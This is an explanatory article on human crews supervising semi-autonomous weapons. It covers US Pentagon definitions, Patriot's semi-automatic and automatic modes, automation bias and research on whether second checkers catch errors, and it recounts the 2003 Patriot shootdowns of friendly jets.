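# Human supervision teams for semi-autonomous weapons systems

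## What is a semi-autonomous weapon, and who supervises it?

Semi-autonomous weapons find and track potential targets automatically but, once activated, should attack only those that a person has selected. Air-defence missile batteries, the missile systems of modern warships and a growing number of drones can work this way. Sensors detect an object, software estimates what it is and how dangerous it is, and a person decides whether to shoot. Some of these systems entered service in the 1980s, long before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), but AI now performs more of the steps before the decision.

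The person who decides seldom works alone. A weapons crew consists of the people at the consoles and those who can order or stop fire, and its members may sit side by side or on different continents. Armed forces divide the work partly because one person could not do it all. They also expect crew members to catch each other's mistakes and the machine's. When nobody catches a mistake, the crew may kill civilians or accidentally attack its own or allied forces, which is called fratricide or friendly fire.

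### The Pentagon's definitions

Armies, companies and scholars classify weapons by autonomy in different ways, but public debate often borrows its terms from US policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. ("Engage" here means attack.) An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

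An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, as the department calls it, selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches. It is also known as a human-supervised autonomous weapon. Operators must have "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. Academic writers prefer to describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

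Under the directive, a semi-autonomous system may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon in its last seconds of flight. The operator must choose the target. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target by themselves after launch, also count as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on.

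An operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security raises a less clear case, in which a drone swarm is sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one and still count as attacking targets that a person selected.

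A weapon's class depends on how people use it as well as on its technical abilities. Anduril, a US defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones. These abilities could qualify it as an autonomous weapon, but its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous one. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision to attack or abort.

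The definitions may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive, with annual reviews to follow. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the first fixed revision cycle since the policy began in 2012. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that a rapid update could endanger US troops and allies. He asked what would offset the risk if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. The 90 days ended in early September, but no replacement was public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text appears to still be in force.

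Targeting doctrine is moving in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, says the Pentagon approved unpublished guidance in April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The guidance says that in current practice a human initiates the action. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A crew that switches from initiating actions to monitoring them is switching from one class of weapon to another, which Patriot missile crews have been able to do for decades by changing a setting.

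### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is an American air-defence system that the US Army and more than a dozen other countries use against aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Its radar detects objects in the air, and its computer keeps a running record, called a track, of each object's position, speed and height. The computer uses the track to classify the object as an aircraft or a type of missile. The battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that queries an aircraft's transponder to check whether it is friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply may still be friendly, since its transponder may be broken or switched off. The computer then ranks the tracks by threat and calculates when an interceptor could reach each one.

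In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer recommends a shot, but an operator must authorise it before the system fires. In automatic mode, the computer fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator halts it. Patriot therefore fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic mode and of a human-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode, although the radar, missiles and people are the same.

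The setting changes what happens when the crew does nothing. If the computer mistakes a friendly jet for a missile while the crew is distracted or still arguing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but shoots down the jet and kills the pilot in automatic mode. If the missile is real, the crew's hesitation may let it through in semi-automatic mode, whereas automatic mode would have intercepted it. Automatic fire exists mainly for attacks in which a crew may have only seconds to respond, or in which too many missiles arrive at once for anyone to approve each shot.

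The Pentagon similarly exempts some autonomous weapons from special review by senior officials. Weapons with only semi-autonomous modes don't need this review, but a weapon that also has an autonomous mode counts as autonomous and normally needs approval before development and again before fielding. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. Automatic air defence systems like Patriot appear to qualify.

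This assumes that the crew knows which mode is on and what it requires of them. The directive therefore calls for displays that show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's. Crews' understanding of their role came under scrutiny after Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Supervising a machine

In either mode, Patriot operators oversee an automated process and step in when needed, instead of scanning the sky or aiming by hand. Engineers call this supervisory control. An airline pilot does the same when watching the altimeter during an autopilot descent, ready to take over if the aircraft fails to level off. The work is easy for long stretches, but it is hard to spot the rare moment when the machine is wrong, and the supervisor often has less practice at the underlying task than someone who does it manually every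 day. Patriot operators have a further handicap, because each symbol on the screen is already the computer's interpretation of a radar echo.

A supervisor needs situation awareness to step in at the right moment. This involves knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out these three levels in the 1990s, and a person can fail at any of them. For example, an operator may see correctly that an aircraft is descending towards the battery but not realise that it is on the approach path to a friendly airfield, and so expect an attack instead of a landing. Checking the screen again might not help, because the information on it is correct.

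Another problem is that operators may believe a screen that is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports or recommends without checking it against other information. An operator who reads "missile" beside a track and doesn't check its speed and height shows this bias, even if the label is correct.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the computer misclassifies a small drone as a bird and raises no alarm, an operator who is waiting for alarms may overlook the drone even though a camera shows it plainly. A commission error means following a wrong machine recommendation despite contradictory information. For example, the computer labels a jet as a missile and the operator fires, even though the object is flying at a jet's speed along a route reserved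 for friendly aircraft.

In semi-automatic mode, a crew that shoots down a friendly jet on the computer's advice has usually made an error of commission. In automatic mode, the same shootdown can result from an error of omission, because the computer does not flag its own mistake and nobody intervenes. Training that only teaches operators to question a recommendation before firing would therefore not address errors of omission.

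Relying on the machine can be reasonable. A computer responds to fast missiles far more quickly than any person can, and a crew that disputed every label would be of little use. Harm comes when nobody looks at evidence that contradicts the machine, or when the person who has that evidence cannot reach the person who fires. The likelihood of these failures depends a good deal on where each person sits.

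### Three kinds of crew

When one crew member verifies another's work, or the machine's output, that is a cross-check. Its value depends on what the checker can see and what he or she is allowed to do about it. Patriot batteries, warships with the Aegis combat system and remotely piloted aircraft distribute both in different ways. Exact titles and duties vary with the unit and the mission, but the main positions are typically these:

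| Position | Sees | May order or do | Well placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patriot:** tactical control officer | Battery's radar tracks and the computer's labels | Fire, within the rules and the battalion's orders; stop fire | A label that does not fit the track's behaviour |
| Tactical control assistant | Much the same picture on a second console | Operates the system on the officer's orders | The officer picking the wrong track |
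| Battalion tactical director | Combined tracks from several batteries and outside sources | Tell batteries to fire, hold or cease | A track that no other sensor confirms |
| **Aegis:** captain and tactical action officer | Large displays and spoken reports | Fire or stop fire | Reports that contradict each other |
| Air warfare coordinator | The whole air picture | Directs the air battle under their authority | A wrong identity or a wrong track number |
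| Identification supervisor | IFF replies, air routes, flight information | Proposes or changes a track's identity | An airliner or friendly aircraft labelled as a threat |
| Air intercept controller | Friendly fighters, by radar and radio | Directs those fighters | A "threat" that is one of them |
| **Remotely piloted aircraft:** pilot and sensor operator | Live video, maps, aircraft data | Release and guide the weapon after clearance; abort | People entering the target area |
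| Intelligence analysts | The same video, often with replay and other intelligence | Nothing; they report | The aircrew misreading the video |
| Ground commander | Reports from troops, often the video too | Approve or stop the strike | Friendly troops or civilians near the target |
| Military lawyer | What the headquarters sees and hears | Nothing; advises the commander | A strike that would break the law or the rules |

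The crew of a Patriot battery controls it from a single truck-mounted cabin, the engagement control station. The tactical control officer, often a lieutenant, sits at one console and an enlisted assistant at another, while a third soldier handles communications. The launchers are unmanned and stand some distance away. The two people at the consoles can easily catch each other's slips, such as a misread symbol or a hand on the wrong control, but they are much less able to catch an error by the radar or the computer, because both of them are looking at its results.

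The battalion command post should be able to help a battery identify what it is tracking. It supervises several batteries, combines their tracks and exchanges data with higher headquarters and other radars, so its tactical director may know that a supposed missile is a returning aircraft. Depending on its orders, the battalion either approves each engagement or lets the battery decide and intervenes only to stop one. Either way, it needs a working data link to help. The battalion also gets many of its tracks from the battery, so if only the battery's radar detects an object, the tactical director has no independent radar data for checking the battery's identification.

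Aegis is the US Navy's system for linking a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Most of the crew members who supervise it work in one room, the combat information center, a dark compartment full of consoles. The captain sits before large displays with the tactical action officer, the watch officer who can order weapons to fire when the captain has delegated that power. Specialists sit around them and draw on different evidence. The identification supervisor checks identification friend or foe (IFF) replies and known air routes, an electronic-warfare operator listens for radar signals that an approaching missile or aircraft may give off, and the air intercept controller talks to friendly pilots by radio.

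An Aegis crew therefore has more independent evidence than two soldiers in a Patriot cabin, and other ships and aircraft add more over data links. But the crew has trouble combining this evidence. The specialists speak over several headset circuits, and nobody can follow them all. An air intercept controller may know exactly where a friendly fighter is without knowing that the air warfare coordinator, a few metres away, is preparing to fire at it. The tactical action officer hears summaries in the order people manage to speak. Aegis can also fire automatically at tracks that meet conditions the crew has set beforehand, which leaves even less time for these conversations.

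Remotely piloted aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper spread the crew over the greatest distance. The pilot and the sensor operator, who controls the camera and the targeting laser, sit side by side in a ground station that may be thousands of kilometres from the aircraft. Intelligence analysts watch the video at another base and send typed messages. The commander whom the strike supports is in the country where it takes place or in a regional headquarters, usually with a lawyer available. A specially qualified controller often passes the clearance to attack to the pilot.

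A Reaper with laser-guided missiles is a marginal case because the directive covers armed aircraft that people fly remotely but excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones. The crew is still worth comparing with the other two because it has the most people who are supposed to check and the most who cannot give an order. An analyst who sees a child in the video can only report it, and the warning can be lost or distorted in a typed message, the aircrew's own reading of the video or a radio call before it reaches the commander. The lawyer can say whether a strike would be lawful if the facts are as described, but mostly depends on the others, many of whom are looking at the same video, to judge whether the men in it are really carrying weapons.

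### Where an error can be caught

In all three crews there are four points at which somebody can still prevent a mistaken attack.

The earliest chance to correct an error comes when the crew or the computer identifies the object. Correction is easiest at this stage, since nobody has committed to anything and there may be time to query the transponder again, call the aircraft by radio or ask another unit what it sees. An error missed here is also the hardest to notice later, because everyone further along receives the label "hostile" without the doubts behind it. The identification supervisor on a ship, the Patriot battalion and the drone's analysts do most of their useful checking at this point. In headquarters where software proposes the targets, this stage may come hours or days before anyone fires.

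Next, someone with engagement authority, the right to order a weapon to fire at a particular target, has to give the order. That person can ask what evidence supports the identification and who disagrees with it. In Patriot's automatic mode, the commander who allowed the mode has in effect already approved every shot that meets the computer's criteria, without seeing any of the objects. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require that judgment to come at the moment of firing.

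After the order to fire, the operator usually has a short interval to select the track and carry out the firing steps before launch. Operating errors can show up in this interval, such as when the track on the console is not the one the officer named. New information can also arrive, such as when the aircraft turns away, answers the IFF query or speaks on the radio. The people best able to react are those at the controls, who are often the most junior and have just received a direct order to fire. In automatic mode, they have no order to carry out and no step at which to pause, only a countdown that they may not be watching.

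Whether a crew can stop an attack after launch depends on the weapon. If a civilian walks into view, a sensor operator guiding a missile by laser can steer it to empty ground by moving the laser spot, though not in the last few seconds of flight. Air-defence crews can order some types of missile to destroy themselves. In US air-defence procedure, "hold fire" means stopping the attack and destroying missiles already in the air where technically possible, whereas "cease fire" lets them fly on, so a person who confuses the two similar phrases may fail to save the aircraft. With a fire-and-forget missile, neither order helps. The Pentagon still counts such missiles as semi-autonomous, but a crew using one has to find any mistake before launch.

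## Does a second person catch what the first one missed?

A second person can catch errors that the first one missed, but often catches fewer than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates. If each operator overlooks one error in ten, the two together will overlook one in a hundred only if the second operator's misses are unrelated to the first's and both stay as attentive as they would be alone.

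### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose that each of two people misses an error with probability p, and that r is the correlation between their misses. When r is 0, one person's miss reveals nothing about the other's. When r is 1, they miss exactly the same errors. The probability that both miss an error is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both people miss an error if their misses are unrelated, and the second is the extra chance that comes from the correlation between their misses. If p is 10% and r is 0, the pair misses 1% of errors, so the second person catches 90% of the errors the first one misses. If r is 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%, and the second person catches only 45% of the errors the first one misses.

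Sharing a task can also raise p, because people tend to put in less effort when others share responsibility, which is called social loafing. If each person's miss rate rises from 10% to 25%, the pair misses about 15.6% of errors at r = 0.5, which is worse than one attentive person. The pair does only as well as that one person if each member's miss rate is about 17%. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) summarises a similar calculation for larger crews by the political scientist Scott Sagan. If loafing makes people about 15% less reliable with each addition to the crew, two or three people still do better than one, but larger crews eventually do worse.

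Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have long had to estimate how closely two human errors are linked. One of their most widely used methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), comes from a 1983 handbook and has five levels of dependence between one action and the next. The analyst first estimates N, the chance that the second action would fail on its own. The formula for the chosen level then gives the chance that it fails once the first has failed. Here are the results for two people who each miss 10% of errors:

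| THERP level | Formula | Second person misses, if the first did | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero dependence | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

High dependence gives the same 5.5% as a correlation of 0.5 because the two calculations are equivalent when both people have the same miss rate. The five dependence levels then correspond to correlations of 0, 0.05, about 0.14, 0.5 and 1.

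Nobody derived these values from data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook gives no documented basis for them and recommended revising them later, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated the dependence between steps that student operators performed on a reactor simulator. Their eight examples ranged from about 20% to 100%, but each came from 16 trials or fewer and concerned two steps by the same person, so they don't measure r for two members of a crew. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since developed a model of how a first failure changes the conditions for later actions, which may suit crews better than a choice among five levels.

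A second checker also raises false alarms. Suppose either person can stop an attack, each wrongly objects to 5% of valid attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated. The team will then hold back 9.75% of valid attacks. A delay may do little harm in a planned strike on a building, but a wrong objection can get a ship's crew killed when a missile is coming towards them. Requiring both people to object would cut the figure to 0.25%, but a mistaken attack would then go ahead whenever either of them missed the error. If each misses 10% of errors, 19% of mistaken attacks would go ahead, almost twice as many as with one person.

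### Pairs in the laboratory

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known comparison of crews and individuals supervising automation. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in more detail. The researchers recruited 144 students for a simplified flying task, with 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched several gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response, but failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, the pilot handled the controls while the co-pilot helped to monitor and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other work.

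Pairs did no better than individuals. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. If two people had independently missed unannounced events at that omission rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

The experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group of students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they had to. The third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no significant difference. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas they get no cue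 when the aid fails to announce an event.

NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel simulator study with professional pilots, and the two-person crews also showed automation bias. But Skitka notes that the study had no comparable group of pilots working alone. The study shows that two trained people can make these errors together, but not whether one pilot would have made more.

Neither study could explain why the second person added so little, because the researchers had not measured how much each person checked. Cymek and colleagues measured this at the Technical University of Berlin with 36 participants, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant. Everyone had two tasks of their own, which involved arithmetic and opening valves in the right order. They also monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had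 to click on two raw readings. Half of the participants believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the team's combined result counted. Partitions separated the participants, and the researchers told them not to talk.

Participants who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses. Those with a partner checked about 85 each, and together the partners covered 125, which did not differ significantly from 112. Two people checking independently would have covered about 137 at the solo rate and about 119 at the reduced rate. The pairs therefore fell short of 137 because each partner checked less, not because their checks overlapped. Over the 48-minute session, people working alone checked slightly more and those with partners slightly less. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured checking effort rather than missed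 errors.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) then included automation failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the team's combined result was no better than one person's. Participants who shared the task but expected individual feedback checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did.

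In these experiments both people monitored at the same time, but weapons crews do much of their checking in sequence. One person identifies a track, and another reviews the identification before approving an attack. Researchers call the check blinded if the second person can't see the first one's answer and nonblinded if they can.

Cymek and Dietrich Manzey tested the blinded and nonblinded versions in 2022, using a quality-control task that participants did alongside two other tasks. Cymek (2024) summarises the results in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. In the blinded version, neither person loafed. In the nonblinded version, the second person saw the ratings of a highly reliable first checker and checked much less, but didn't put the saved effort into the other tasks. In both versions, the two people together still found more defects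 than one person.

The 2024 paper adds two experiments without competing tasks. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for rare letter Es among similar-looking Fs. Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors to calculate a team score. In the blinded experiment, with 60 participants, people working alone found about 40% of the targets and teams found 71%. Two solo inspectors working independently would have found about 64% between them, so this time the second person provided the full expected benefit. But teams also averaged 3.0 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

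In the nonblinded experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted to be correct. Second inspectors spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, though only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. In the last quarter of the images, the marks disappeared, as if the partner had become tired or distracted. Teams still found 67% of the targets there, compared with 36% for people working alone.

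These results are more favourable than those of earlier studies. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None showed that two people detected more errors than one. The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Cymek concludes that a second person is most useful where one person performs poorly, misses are much worse than false alarms, and neither person has other work to do at the same time. The search for hidden letters fits this description. A weapons crew usually has several jobs at once, and its false alarms can have serious consequences.

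How carefully people check a partner's work also depends on the partner's reputation. In a 1997 laboratory study that Cymek describes, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but this did not happen when the colleague was less reliable. Crew members may therefore be less careful when checking the work of colleagues they trust more. People may treat machines the same way. Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off* describes a 2023 study in which 44 volunteers inspected electronic components, some alone and others after a robot had supposedly inspected them, and reports that working with the robot also led to loafing. Software that acts as a second checker could add its own errors and reduce the human's effort.

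### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have far more experience with routine second checks than researchers can reproduce in a laboratory. In many hospitals, two nurses must verify the patient, drug and dose before giving certain medicines. A check is independent when each nurse works out or looks up the details separately. Researchers call it a primed check if the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "five milligrams, is that right?"

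Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. In 92.5% of these cases, the first nurse primed the second by sharing information that could influence the check. Only 1%, or 36 doses, were checked independently. Mandatory double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors, and it took an average of 6.4 minutes each time. When double-checking was optional, the doses nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors. People may check better when they see a reason to, but those nurses may also have been more careful in general.

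Interviews and observations help explain why independence is so rare. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that nurses primed each other partly because they lacked time and staff, and that they considered the second check unnecessary for familiar patients and medicines. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, also cite interruptions, crowded medication rooms and the difficulty of finding a second nurse, and note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A signature in the records shows that two people were involved, but not that both checked.

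Removing mandatory double checks may do little harm when the second person usually knows the first person's result before checking. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* reports on an evaluation that followed 4,417 children for 40 months after the removal of mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines. Medication errors, deaths in hospital and length of stay did not increase.

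*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 hospital studies and found too little evidence to decide whether double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), an earlier simulation, favoured two nurses over one, though the pairs still missed many errors.

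The most direct evidence is a randomised simulation trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. In 41 two-hour sessions, pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines, some with planted errors, using either single checks or independent double checks. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks 77.7%. Two unrelated checks at the single-check rate would have caught about 89%. The formula gives 77.7% when r is about 0.49, almost exactly THERP's value for high dependence. This estimate attributes the whole shortfall to correlation, though some of it was probably due to lower effort.

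Double checking helped experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with double checks. Nurses with less than five years of experience caught 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. But they also showed the clearest social loafing, detecting 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Since correlated errors can make a second check useless but can't make two checkers worse than one, the decline, if real, must come from reduced effort or from one nurse distracting or misleading the other.

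### From students to weapons crews

These percentages are not a reliable estimate for a missile battery crew. The Berlin participants were mostly students who had learned the task that day, while a weapons crew trains together for months and knows its equipment. Skilled people make fewer simple errors. Yang and Park used data from students because professional operators hardly ever made mistakes on the simplified reactor simulator. When the first person misses little, the second has less to catch, and the remaining errors may be ones that both people would miss.

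Crews can also talk to each other, whereas partitions separated the Berlin pairs, so a participant with doubts could not ask a partner to look again. In an air-defence cabin, one question may be enough to prevent a mistaken shootdown. But conversation can spread an error if the first person to speak is confident and outranks everyone else. The experiments had no ranks, and no participant risked being killed by a missile the crew failed to stop.

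Loafing could be stronger or weaker in service than in the laboratory. Crew members who believe that a mistake may kill a friend have better reasons to concentrate than students earning 20 euros. But laboratory participants know that someone is watching them, and they work for an hour rather than a long, uneventful shift. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the Berlin researchers say they expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. People also overlook rare targets more often than common ones, even when they are trained and motivated. About 10% of the simulated mammograms contained a target, but a battery may operate for weeks without a wrong identification that matters.

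Research on actual weapons crews is scarce. In *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, a master's thesis on Apache attack helicopters, Bakx (2010) proposes that having two pilots provides "social redundancy" when enemy troops are hard to recognise. But Apaches normally fly with two pilots, so there are no solo crews to compare them with.

The pilots and nurses are therefore the best available guide, because they were professionals doing versions of their own jobs. They still missed errors when working in pairs. The students' results are more useful for showing how a second check can fail than for predicting how often it will. Second checkers loafed in an experiment that showed them a partner's answers, but not in a separate one that hid them. People who expected individual feedback also checked more than a comparable group who did not. A crew's commander can change both conditions.

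### What makes a check independent?

To catch the first person's mistake, a second person most needs separate data. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. By this definition, the two soldiers in a Patriot cabin check each other's reading of the system's label for a track, but not the label itself. They could compare the label with data from a second radar, a reply from the aircraft's transponder or a call from a fighter controller.

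Without separate data, the crew remains exposed to common-mode errors, in which one faulty source defeats several checks at once. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes a DC-10 airliner with several hydraulic lines meant to back each other up. They all ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part cut every line.

A crew can be very good at catching slips and still miss common-mode errors, which fool every member at once. Suppose that two operators each miss 10% of errors. Nine in ten errors are slips, which they miss independently, and one in ten is a false label, which fools both of them or neither. Together they miss 1% of the slips but 10% of the false labels, or 1.9% of all errors, and false labels account for more than half of these misses. Adding a third operator who sees the same label would nearly eliminate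 missed slips but would lower the overall miss rate only to about 1.1%. Adding a source of data that the first two operators lack would help more.

The second checker should also answer before hearing the first answer. On a warship, the air warfare coordinator could ask the identification supervisor "What is track 4123?" instead of "Confirm track 4123 is hostile?", so that the supervisor has to look at the evidence rather than just agree. A blinded check usually takes longer and may produce more objections. It also doesn't fix bad data. Two people who never speak can still believe the same false label, so hiding the first answer cannot replace a separate source.

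Finally, one person has to be responsible for the check. If everyone watches the screen, each person can assume that somebody else is watching more closely. Norman mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because engineers had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. A crew can avoid some of this by assigning one member to compare each suspected missile's speed and height with its label, and then reviewing that member's work after the exercise. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* suggests that expecting such a review can be enough to restore the benefit of a second person. Whoever does the check also needs the time and skill to do it, so making the most junior person responsible while they also answer two radios would not improve the check.

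### The nuclear two-person rule

The best-known military use of a second person is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. US rules require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or to certain critical components and codes. Each must know the task well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers verify a launch order and turn their keys at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to operate both.

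The two-person rule mainly guards against sabotage, theft and unauthorised launches. A rogue officer needs an accomplice, and the chance of finding one on the same shift is small. If one officer in 10,000 were willing to launch without orders, and the officers' intentions were unrelated, both officers would be willing in only one pair in 100 million. The rule works so well here because one person's wish to commit a crime does not normally make the other want to commit it too.

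The two-person rule is less effective against honest mistakes, because the same evidence can mislead both officers. If a president orders a launch after a false warning of attack, the order will still carry the correct codes, and both officers will find it authentic. Neither can see the radar data behind the warning. The rule does catch some mistakes, such as a technician skipping a step in front of a colleague who knows the procedure. But if two operators at an air-defence battery had to press a button after reading the same track label, the requirement would add very little protection against a wrong label, even though it would guard well against a rogue operator.

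## Why did Patriot crews shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews twice shot down friendly jets that their screens showed as missiles. The first was a British Tornado and the second, ten days later, was a US Navy F/A-18. All three people aboard the two aircraft died. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2007) counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign. Nine were successful engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two (18%) were the friendly jets.

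Between the two shootdowns, some commanders added a check that was supposed to give them a second look before any missile launch, but a Patriot still shot down the F/A-18 and killed its pilot with that check in place.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, lists several safeguards that had already failed.

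The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a jet descending towards its own airfield met them. The criteria covered the many types of missile in use around the world instead of only the threat known to exist in Iraq.

A transponder reply would have prevented the misclassification. Coalition aircraft could reply in Mode 4, which was encrypted, or Mode 1, which was not. The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The codes would not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power, but the board still thought their absence made the accident more likely. The crew was right to look for evidence against the computer's classification, but the lack of a reply could not show whether the aircraft was hostile.

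The battalion might have recognised the aircraft, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider air picture. The board suspected that this also made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes. The late equipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards that seemed independent.

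According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but the difference matters because a crew can make a radio call in a minute and probably can't in ten seconds. In either case, the crew's training favoured firing. The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and practised against generic threats more than on recognising false alarms.

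A Pentagon news story, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed them, but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

### The F/A-18

Pilots soon came to fear Patriot. On March 25, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had illuminated the aircraft, according to an MIT student project, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004). Nobody was hurt. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home (UPI, 2003).

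After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby while leaving the computer in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the computer could still classify a track and select it for attack, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted time to check the targets the computer had selected.

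Just after midnight on April 2, White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, on their way back to the ship. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile to the battalion's command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected the track and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. According to the official summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the operators were "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

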